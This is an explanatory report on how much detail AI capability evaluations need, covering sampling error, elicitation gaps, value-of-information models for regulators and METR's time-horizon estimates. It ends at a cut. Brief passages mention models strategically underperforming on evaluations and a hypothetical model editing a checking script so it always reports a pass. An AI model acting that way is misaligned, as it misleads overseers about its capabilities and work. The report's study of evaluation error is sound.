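# When More Detailed AI Capability Evaluations Are Worth Their Cost

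## What a capability evaluation measures, and where its error comes from

A capability evaluation is meant to show what an AI model can do when someone gets it to perform well, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. Developers and government institutes run these tests before a release, for instance to judge whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer network. Companies use them to choose between models, and forecasters compare results over time to estimate how fast capabilities grow. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The headline result is usually a single number, the share of tasks solved.

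That number depends on the model, the task set and the protocol together, though readers often treat it as a property of the model alone. The protocol is all the evaluator's choices about how to test the model: prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts, feedback and scoring rule. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that lets it act in steps and use tools. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and produce in one attempt. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) expresses the score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer.

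### One task, from prompt to score

Suppose a program that adds up a shop's sales prints the wrong totals, and the model has to find and fix the bug. The evaluator makes a choice at every stage.

1. The evaluator writes the instructions. They may contain only the complaint, or they may also tell the model to plan first and to test its repair before handing it in.
2. The instructions go to the model through a provider's interface. A content filter there may reject the request before the model has produced a word. Zhu and colleagues point out that a scorer which looks only at final answers will record this as a failed task, unless the evaluator logs such events separately.
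3. The model replies with a command, say to open a file. The scaffold has to recognise the command in the model's output. If the format is slightly off, one scaffold repairs it or asks again, and another throws it away.
4. The contents of the file go back to the model, and the history grows. Once it exceeds what the model can take in at once, the scaffold drops the oldest part or summarises it, and the line that mattered may go with it.
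5. The loop runs until the model declares itself finished or uses up its token budget. The evaluator has set that budget, and has also decided whether the model sees the results of any tests along the way and whether it gets another attempt.
6. Hidden tests check the repaired program. The evaluator may give 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything else, or half marks for locating the fault without mending it. With several attempts, the evaluator also has to choose between averaging them and counting any success.

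A model that could repair the program can still score 0 because of a choice the evaluator made at any of these stages. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim with no account of how the testers elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Three meanings of resolution

An evaluation's resolution is the smallest difference in capability it can detect. Evaluators can increase resolution in three ways, and "detailed" can refer to any of them, which causes some confusion.

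The most familiar way is to add tasks and repeated runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a test will reliably pick up. With the usual settings (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of catching a real difference) it comes to

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n)

where n is the number of questions, K the number of runs per question, ω² the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' true success rates, and σ²_A and σ²_B each model's run-to-run variance. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten brings δ down from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. To detect a difference of 3 points he needs about 969 questions, and that is with run-to-run noise assumed away. Because n sits under a square root, halving δ by adding questions takes four times as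 many of them.

An evaluator can also make the scale finer by spreading tasks more evenly over levels of difficulty or by giving partial credit. If every task is either too easy or too hard for the models being compared, even a thousand tasks will not separate them. Half marks in the sales example would separate a model that located the fault from one that never opened the right file. Spreading tasks over levels of difficulty is hard because the people who write the tasks may misjudge how difficult they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) estimated question difficulty from 22 language models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, and found only a weak relation to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

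The remaining way is to break the score down by skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) does this with "capability slices", groups of test items that share a task type, a solving operation and similar conditions. NIST's difficulty estimates are a simple case, showing that chemistry was harder for the tested models than physics or biology. However, a breakdown leaves fewer tasks behind each score, which widens the margin of error. For a model that solves half of 200 tasks, the margin is about 7 points either way. If the same tasks are split into ten slices of 20, the margin for each slice is about 22 points.

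### Four sources of error

Four sources of error can make a benchmark score differ from what a particular user could get a model to do: the selection of tasks, random variation between runs, elicitation, and differences between test tasks and real use.

Task selection adds error because a benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger population of similar possible tasks, and a different sample would have given a different score. The number of tasks can also make the score look more precise than it is. When several questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage gets them all wrong, so the questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller recomputed the standard error for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, and the correct figure was about three times the one calculated as if the questions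 were independent.

Scores vary between runs because of randomness in the model and in the setup used to test it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a complete rerun of one model on 15 customer-service tasks with an identical configuration. The score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores still varied between runs when temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was zero. If question difficulty is spread uniformly, as Miller assumes, a second run per question removes a third of the variance in the score, and further runs can't remove more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

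Task selection and run-to-run chance together make up sampling error, the error that shrinks as the number of tasks and runs grows.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, scaffolds that let the model refine its work, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Larger token budgets and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) are also elicitation techniques. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score the evaluator obtains and the score the relevant user would obtain with the best elicitation available to them. Elicitation uncertainty is uncertainty about the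 size of that gap. Adding tasks does not reduce this uncertainty, because the evaluator tests the model on the extra tasks under the same protocol.

The step from test tasks to real use is the least measured of the four, and its error can run in either direction. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so yields a precise but incomplete estimate. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment researchers sent to NIST, draws on over 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models. The researchers call their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports in which agents do worse, or at least differently, in deployment than on benchmarks.

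### What a 95% interval covers

The interval printed next to a score normally comes from a textbook formula. With n independent tasks scored 0 or 1 and an average score s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of s. Miller shows that the variance behind it has two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs of the same task) / n

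So the interval takes in both kinds of sampling error, even if the evaluator ran each task only once.

That holds if the claim is about accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. If the claim is only about accuracy on the fixed questions in the benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, task selection adds no error and a valid interval is narrower. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so it matters which one a table reports.

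Many published figures account for less error than the formula would. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reviewed current practice and found that the coding benchmark SWE-bench reports scores with no interval, while Terminal-Bench 2.0, MLE-bench and PaperBench count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. OpenAI resamples a model's attempts at each problem and concedes in its system cards that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

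Neither the full formula nor the rerun-only version includes elicitation or the step to real use. Both are sources of unmodelled uncertainty, which the reported interval leaves out because nobody has put a distribution on it or because somebody ignored it. More data can make the omission worse. For Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Messing simulated intervals using one judge model and one prompt in place of the human voters. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts. At 100 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained the target about as often as they should. At 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the answer specific to that judge and prompt. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit for agents. On the nine benchmarks it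 analysed, infinitely many extra tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, given how few scaffolds the data covered.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 independent tasks, with one attempt each and a modest token budget. The model solves 80, for a score of 40% with a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval from 33% to 47%. A colleague then runs the same tasks with four times the budget and lets the model see the error messages from its own failed tests. It solves 116, or 58%, with an interval from 51% to 65%. The second score is 11 points above the top of the first interval because that interval applies only to tasks of the same kind run under the first protocol.

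### Why the elicitation error mostly runs one way

A model that genuinely repairs the sales program under any protocol has shown that it can, but a failure may be due to the model or to something the evaluator could have fixed. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests frontier models, calls the fixable causes "spurious" bottlenecks and asks evaluators to sort them from "real" ones. Spurious bottlenecks can be mundane. Messing tried five wordings of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off. He excluded that wording, but marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%.

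Faults of this kind almost always lower a score rather than raise it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a provider's capability evaluation as a lower bound. It also notes that models can strategically underperform on these tests, which lowers the score further.

Exceptions, where an error inflates the score, are not unusual. One is contamination, where the model or its scaffold has already been exposed to the answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* relays a finding that the official few-shot agent for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, shows the model worked examples, some of which overlap with the benchmark's test set. A model can also inflate its score by exploiting scoring bugs. If it edited the checking script to always report a pass, it would get full marks even though the shop's totals were still wrong.

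METR advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and scaffold. But if they choose it by trying many versions on the same tasks that produce the final score, the score will partly reflect luck. Messing puts the expected inflation at the standard deviation of the pipeline's noise times the expected maximum of K random draws, which is about two standard deviations for 27 versions. One investigation found 27 private Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena before that model's launch. Evaluators can avoid this inflation by choosing the version on separate tasks.

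The gap is defined by what the relevant user could obtain, so an evaluator can also err by getting more out of a model than that user could. UK AISI notes that malicious actors vary widely in technical skill, subject expertise and access to computing power, so a score from an elaborate multi-agent setup may overstate what an unskilled attacker would get. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the expected context of use.

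### When the omitted error is the larger one

Let T be the share of tasks the model would solve under the best elicitation available to the relevant user, and let g be the elicitation gap. Leaving real use aside, the observed score is T − g plus sampling error, and its expected squared distance from T is g² + SE², where SE is the standard error. In the invented example, suppose the colleague's 58% equals T. Then g is 18 points, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of the first evaluation is 18.3 points. Quadrupling the tasks to 800 halves the standard error but lowers the typical error only to 18.1 points. If the gap were 2 points, the same 600 extra tasks would lower the typical error from 4.0 to 2.6 points.

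When the gap is large, extra tasks therefore do little to reduce squared error, but their value also depends on the decision they inform. A regulator who restricts any model able to solve half the tasks would wrongly clear this one at 40%, and would very probably do so with 800 tasks as well. But if a buyer compares two models under one protocol and the gap is about the same for both, it cancels out of the difference, and sampling error may be most of what remains. So even when the error that an interval omits is large, shrinking the error that it reports is worth paying for if the value of information exceeds the cost of getting it. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a result before deciding.

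## How to calculate what a finer evaluation is worth

An evaluator can calculate the value of information before running a test, because the calculation averages over all the results the test might give. The method is not specific to AI. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed it for business sampling problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is another early text.

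### When information is worth nothing

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100, carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. If the chance of rain is 30%, the average loss is 30 without the umbrella and 35 with it, so the person leaves it at home.

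A perfect forecast would bring the average cost down to zero, so it is worth 30. A forecast that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, brings the average cost down to 13, so it is worth 17. But a forecast that is right 52% of the time is worth nothing, even though it carries some information. When it predicts rain, the chance of rain rises from 30% to about 32%, but the umbrella is worth taking only if the chance is above 33%, so the person would leave it at home whatever the forecast.

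The general definitions have the same shape. Write B(a, θ) for the benefit of action a when the unknown quantity is θ, and E for an average over what the decision-maker doesn't know. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

EVPI = E[max over a of B(a, θ)] − max over a of E[B(a, θ)]

and the expected value of sample information (EVSI), meaning the value of a real and imperfect test, is

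EVSI = E[max over a of E[B(a, θ) | data]] − max over a of E[B(a, θ)]

In the first term of each formula, the decision-maker learns something before picking the best action, while in the second they pick without learning anything. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives both formulas and subtracts the cost of the study from EVSI to get the net benefit of sampling. If every possible result leads to the same action, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing. A theorem in the lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* states that if a free experiment might change the decision, waiting for the result is strictly better.

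### A model of a threshold decision

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to restrict an AI model. Let θ be the model's true capability (T in the previous section), measured in points from 0 to 100. The regulator wants to restrict the model if θ is above a threshold c. A wrong choice causes a loss of k for every point between θ and c, so the loss is 10k for clearing a model 10 points above the threshold or restricting one 10 points below it.

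Before the test, the regulator's beliefs about θ follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The test then gives

score = θ − g + noise

where g is the elicitation gap. With n independent tasks, the noise has variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation for a single task. The regulator doesn't know g but has an expected value for it, perhaps from experiments on earlier models, and adds this to the score. The actual gap may still differ from the expected one, and τ is the standard deviation of that difference. Running more tasks under the same protocol leaves τ² where it was.

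After the test, the regulator's best estimate of θ moves from μ₀ towards the corrected score by the fraction

w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + τ² + σ²/n)

so an unreliable score moves it less. The regulator can't know in advance where the updated estimate will land, but can calculate how widely it will vary. Its standard deviation is

s = σ₀² / √(σ₀² + τ² + σ²/n)

and the value of the test is

EVSI = k · s · [φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u))], with u = |μ₀ − c| / s

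where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. In words, EVSI is k times the average distance by which the updated estimate crosses the threshold, counting zero when it stays on the side where it started. Raiffa and Schlaifer treat this type of problem, with two actions and costs proportional to distance, at length.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the gap is unrelated to θ and that the error around the expected gap follows a symmetrical bell curve, although real elicitation failures mostly push scores down.

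### The value of more tasks and of better elicitation

In an invented example, the prior mean is 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and the threshold is 60, so the regulator initially sees a 25% chance that the model is above the threshold. A single task has a standard deviation of 50 points, the largest possible for a task scored pass or fail. The elicitation uncertainty τ is 12 points. Without a test, the regulator clears the model.

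| Evaluation | s | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, τ = 12 | 11.3 | 1.18k |
| 400 tasks, τ = 12 | 11.6 | 1.25k |
| Unlimited tasks, τ = 12 | 11.7 | 1.28k |
| 100 tasks, τ = 6 | 13.3 | 1.74k |
| 100 tasks, τ = 0 | 14.2 | 2.02k |
| Perfect information | 15.0 | 2.27k |

Going from 100 tasks to 400 adds about 0.08k. Halving τ while staying at 100 tasks adds about 0.56k, roughly seven times as much. If k were $1 million, the regulator should pay at most about $76,000 for the 300 extra tasks and at most about $564,000 for the work that halves τ.

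Quadrupling the number of tasks removes three quarters of σ²/n, and halving τ removes three quarters of τ². Here σ²/n is 25 and τ² is 144, so halving τ removes more. In this model, that is true whenever τ is larger than the standard error of the score, which is 5 points at 100 tasks. If τ were 3, the extra tasks would be worth more. How to split a budget also depends on what each improvement costs, which this report covers later.

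Both improvements lose their value when the threshold is far from anything the regulator expects. With a threshold of 90 instead of 60, the whole 100-task test is worth less than 0.001k, because almost no score would lead the regulator to restrict the model.

Some evaluators have no threshold and want only an accurate estimate. If their loss is the squared error, the value of a test is the variance it removes, which in this model is s². This is 128 squared points for 100 tasks, 135 for 400 tasks, and 177 for 100 tasks with τ halved. So better elicitation keeps its advantage in this example even without a threshold.

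### What happens when the evaluator assumes τ is zero

An evaluator who treats the usual 95% interval as the whole error in effect sets τ to zero. In the invented case, this evaluator values the 100-task test at 2.02k, although it is worth 1.18k when used properly. They also expect the 300 extra tasks to add about 0.18k, more than twice the correct figure.

Assuming that τ is zero also changes how the evaluator uses the score. The regulator should restrict the model when the updated estimate is above 60. With τ at zero, the estimate moves 90% of the way from 50 to the score, so the evaluator restricts the model at any score above 61. With τ at 12, the estimate should move only 57% of the way, so the score has to exceed 67.5 to justify a restriction. If the corrected score is 65, the overconfident evaluator updates to 63.5 and restricts the model. The correct estimate is 58.6, so the model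 should not be restricted.

The wrong rule, acting on scores above 61, yields about 0.99k on average, compared with 1.18k for the correct rule. Switching costs nothing and gains 0.19k, more than double what the regulator would gain from 300 more tasks. If the evaluator keeps the wrong rule and buys the tasks anyway, they gain about 0.06k, a third of what they expected.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a similar mistake in people who take advice from an AI system. The person and the system have often seen some of the same evidence, but the person treats the advice as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. Similarly, tasks run under one protocol share an elicitation error, but an evaluator who sets τ to zero treats the tasks as independent.

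Amin and colleagues split the benefit of a signal into its value when used optimally, minus a penalty for misusing it. The value can't be negative, because an optimal user can ignore the signal. But the penalty can be larger than the value, and then the information makes decisions worse. This happens in the invented case if τ is really 20 and the evaluator still assumes zero. Used correctly, the 100-task test would be worth 0.57k, but the overconfident evaluator ends up about 0.11k worse off than with no test. With 400 tasks, the loss grows to about 0.13k because the extra tasks make the evaluator trust the score even more.

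### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

So far a wrong choice has cost the same in both directions, which is often unrealistic for safety decisions. Suppose a false alarm still costs k per point but a missed danger costs 10k per point. The regulator can no longer just ask which side of 60 the estimate falls on. They have to weigh the chance of each mistake and its likely size, and both depend on how uncertain θ still is after the test. The remaining standard deviation is

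v = √(σ₀² − s²)

and at a cost ratio of ten to one the regulator should restrict the model once the updated estimate is above c − 0.90v. With 100 tasks and τ at 12, v is 9.8 points. The estimate then has to exceed only 51.1, which corresponds to a corrected score of 52.

The evaluator who assumes τ is zero calculates v as 4.7 and restricts a model only if it scores above 56. This threshold is too high, whereas under equal costs the same evaluator's threshold was too low. Overconfidence makes the evaluator trust high scores too much, which lowers the threshold, and leave too small a margin for error, which raises it. In this example the two effects cancel at a cost ratio of about four to one, and above that the smaller margin matters more. Whether an overconfident evaluation is cautious or permissive therefore depends on the costs.

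Without a test, a regulator who considers clearing a model above the threshold ten times as bad as restricting one below it would restrict this model, even though it has only a 25% chance of exceeding the threshold. A test is now useful because it can identify models that are safe to clear. Calculated by numerical integration, the gain is about 0.3k from 300 extra tasks and about 2.0k from halving τ through better elicitation. Both gains are close to four times their earlier values, and better elicitation is still worth about seven times as much as the extra tasks.

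The loss from each kind of error might also be fixed, so that it doesn't grow with distance from the threshold. If wrongly allowing the model is ten times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the regulator should restrict it whenever the chance that θ exceeds c is above 1 in 11.

### When τ itself is unknown

All these figures are calculated as if τ were known, but it usually isn't. If the evaluator can put a probability distribution on τ, they can still use the method by averaging over the possible values when updating the estimate, except that the short formula no longer applies. More often, they will have only a plausible range for τ and no good reason to favour one part of it.

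Iskandar proposes calculating the value of information under every distribution the evidence allows, then reporting the lowest and highest results. Suppose τ could be anywhere from 6 to 20 in the invented case, with equal costs again. The 300 extra tasks are then worth between 0.03k and 0.14k, and halving τ is worth between 0.21k and 0.80k. The regulator can be sure that halving τ is worth more, since its lowest value is above the highest value for the tasks. They can't be sure the tasks are worth buying at 0.1k, because they are if τ is 6 but not if τ is 12. A single best guess for τ would have hidden this uncertainty. Iskandar keeps this range separate from the value of information to someone who follows a fixed worst-case rule, which can be higher than anything in the range. Such rules belong with the case for bounds and safety margins.

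A rough guess at τ may be good enough for acting on the score. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020), a paper on computer simulations, suggests adding perhaps 10% extra error for the ways a simulation may differ from reality, and argues that this is much better than ignoring them. In the invented case, with equal costs and τ really at 12, an evaluator who guesses 10 gets 1.16k from the 100-task test, almost the full 1.18k. Guessing 18 allows for too much error and gives 0.99k, no better than guessing zero, because the evaluator then ignores scores that should have changed the decision.

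### The value of improving the protocol

Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, show how to calculate the value of resolving uncertainty that a model leaves out. They work with computer models, such as those health economists use to compare treatments, that calculate an outcome from a chain of smaller functions. Because any of these functions may be wrong, they add a "discrepancy term" to each one, which is the difference between the function's output and the true value of the quantity it is meant to calculate. They put a probability distribution on these terms and calculate how much a decision-maker would gain by learning their values.

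They interpret the result, loosely, as an upper bound on the "expected value of model improvement". Intuitively, a better model can at most remove the discrepancies. According to a press release carried by Solar Daily, the analysis also indicates which part of the model contributes most of the structural uncertainty.

The ceiling also applies to AI evaluations, with the protocol in place of the computer model. In the invented case, learning the elicitation error exactly would raise the value of the 100-task test from 1.18k to 2.02k, so no amount of elicitation work can be worth more than about 0.85k to this decision. By the same reasoning, extra tasks can't be worth more than about 0.10k, however many the evaluator adds. A regulator can use these ceilings to turn down a proposal before anyone has worked out how well it would perform. But they apply to only one decision, and a better protocol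 may be useful for many later ones.

The distributions are harder to carry over. Someone has to estimate how large the discrepancies might be, and the ceiling is only as accurate as that estimate. If the evaluator in the invented case believed τ was 3 when it was really 12, they would calculate a ceiling of 0.08k for elicitation work and a gain of 0.17k from the 300 extra tasks. They would buy the tasks, and the calculation would seem to justify the purchase.

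The parts of a protocol also interact. A larger token budget may be useless while the scaffold discards the early part of the history, but may help a great deal once that is fixed. An evaluator can still write separate discrepancy terms for the budget and the scaffold, but has to model how they depend on each other. One overall τ may be easier to defend.

### Large samples with a fixed bias

An error that does not shrink with n can also do damage when the evaluator has no estimate of it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, studied this in opinion polls. He shows that the error of a sample average is exactly

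error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ_G

where f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ_G is how much people vary in the attribute being counted, and ρ is the correlation between having that attribute and ending up in the sample. In a proper random sample ρ is zero on average, and it gets closer to zero as the population grows. When people choose whether to respond, ρ can stay at some small fixed value.

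For Trump voters in a large 2016 survey, Meng estimates the correlation ρ at about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make 2.3 million responses, from 1% of eligible voters, only about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the actual margin would be about 5 points. Meng calls this false confidence in large datasets the Big Data Paradox.

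In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election and found the same pattern in each state. For estimating Trump's share, the survey's 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth at most a random sample of 19, and its 85 respondents in Vermont were worth at most a random sample of 12.

Meng also gives a formula for how often a nominal 95% interval contains the truth when the estimate has a fixed bias. The probability is about Φ(2 − b) − Φ(−2 − b), where b is the bias divided by the standard error. Suppose an AI evaluation has an uncorrected elicitation gap of 12 points and, as before, a single-task standard deviation of 50. The interval then contains the true capability 79% of the time with 25 tasks, 34% with 100, and 0.3% with 400.

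*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a remark that the paradox arises because error bars show only the sampling error when they should show the total error. In the invented case, where τ is 12 and the evaluator has corrected for the expected gap, going from 100 to 400 tasks shrinks the usual interval from about 10 points either side to 5, but shrinks an interval that includes τ only from 26 to 24.5. The extra tasks are still worth a little, which is why the value in the earlier table rises from 1.18k to 1.25k. Meng's result is a warning about misplaced confidence, and it doesn't imply that a larger sample is worse for someone who knows how large the bias might be.

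The point that a sample can't reveal its own bias also carries over. Everyone in a poll has responded, so the answers contain no direct evidence about how responding relates to voting. Similarly, an evaluator can't learn from a thousand tasks under one protocol how much better the model would do under another. They need to try a second protocol or find evidence elsewhere.

Chooi used the average ρ from 2016 to correct the 2024 poll, which cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. He adds that this probably worked because the bias was similar in both years, and that it may not be in future. An evaluator who subtracts the average gap found in earlier AI models relies on the same assumption but has less chance to check it, because nobody ever observes θ, whereas pollsters learn the true vote on election night. When someone finds better elicitation, the evaluator learns only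 the minimum size of the old gap.

The identity itself does not apply to elicitation. Meng assumes that every recorded answer is correct and that the error comes from who was recorded. When elicitation fails, the record is wrong, because the evaluator enters a zero for a task the model could have solved. His result that the error, relative to that of a random sample, grows with the square root of the population size therefore has no counterpart here. A 12-point gap stays the same size whether the benchmark represents a thousand possible tasks or a million. The identity would apply to the choice of tasks, for instance if the tasks that are easiest to score automatically are also the easiest for models to solve.

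Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, criticise the framework on similar grounds. They had a stake in the argument because they were defending a COVID-19 survey that they had helped to design and run, but they back it with a simulation. Critics had used Meng's method to calculate that the survey's 250,000 weekly US responses estimated the national vaccination rate only as accurately as a random sample of 20. Reinhart and Tibshirani found that a random sample would need nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did in late March 2021, close to its worst date on this measure. A bias that is about the same everywhere largely cancels out of a ranking, as a shared elicitation gap does when a buyer compares two AI models.

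## The case for more tasks and finer scales

In the invented example, 300 extra tasks added little because the first 100 already gave a standard error of 5 points. Real evaluations can have far less data in the range that matters for a decision. The best-known case is the suite METR uses to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's influential chart of these horizons helped start calls for a slowdown in AI development.

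### From human working time to a time horizon

METR begins by giving each task a length. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and asks them to finish the task as quickly as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times.

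The AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because the suite contains families of similar tasks, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a lone task.

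The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For example, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates using a different suite. The procedure draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to this artificial dataset and records the new horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. The interval covers both parts of sampling error, from tasks and from attempts, but it doesn't cover variation in the scaffold or the token budget, because the procedure never redraws them.

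### How few long tasks there are

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite current at the time of METR's 2026 analyses, has 228 tasks. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Tasks that a model always or never solves add little precision to the estimate of its horizon, so for a model with a horizon of many hours, the long tasks are the informative ones. METR counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and has human completion times for only 5 of them.

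Critics made a similar complaint about the original suite of 170 tasks. They counted just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. One critic pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of just under an hour, even though it solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, of which there were only about six.

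A few long tasks can greatly affect the uncertainty of an estimate. With the original suite, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. With version 1.1, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but the narrowing came almost entirely from the change in tasks, because the interval stayed almost as wide when METR ran the old tasks on the new software.

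The interval shrank by about 40% on a logarithmic scale. The square-root rule would predict a reduction of about 14% from the growth in the whole suite, and about 33% from the growth in tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. The long tasks therefore probably account for most of the improvement. The narrower interval could also have changed the decision of a regulator who planned to restrict any model with a horizon of 16 hours. The regulator could not have ruled out such a horizon for Opus 4.5 under the first interval, but could have under the second, leaving aside errors that the intervals omit.

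Adding tasks didn't narrow every interval. For GPT-5, the top of the interval was about four times the bottom in both versions. Its estimated horizon rose by 55% with the new suite, which moved it into a range with fewer tasks.

Running the same tasks more often would not narrow the interval much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks all had a success rate of 50%, going from six runs per task to unlimited runs would remove only about 8% of the variance in the average score, so a much narrower interval requires more tasks.

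### METR's analysis of its own errors

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. METR then published an analysis of other possible errors, focusing on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the top of the suite's range of task lengths.

| Source of error | Possible effect on the 50% horizon | Would more tasks reduce it? |
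|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes, especially long tasks |
| Choice of curve | Down by up to 35% | Partly, if the tasks are long |
| Public tasks included | Down 40% for Opus 4.6 without them, usually 5–10% either way for other models | Partly, if the tasks are private |
| Noise in human times | Down by perhaps 30%, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% | No, but more human timings would |

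Only the first of these is in METR's interval, but METR considers it the largest and finds that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimate inside the interval. This is good evidence for adding tasks. However, the square-root rule assumes that new tasks come from the same population as the old ones, and METR thinks the tasks it added in version 1.1 probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for recent models rose. METR says it has no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, so part of the change between versions reflects a change in what the suite measures.

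The choice of curve matters because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve flattens to accommodate them, which raises the 50% horizon. METR tested the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

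Adding long tasks would limit this problem by showing where success drops off, which short tasks cannot show. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would still solve about 37% of 30-hour tasks, and the suite has no longer tasks to test what happens beyond that. METR tried about ten other curves, and the horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. The estimates generally varied less for models further from the edge of the suite.

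METR's comparison of public and private tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect a result. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers may have trained on it. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four problems in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. If the suite had included more tasks of other kinds at the same length, these four would have counted for less.

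### Why more tasks do not fix noisy human times

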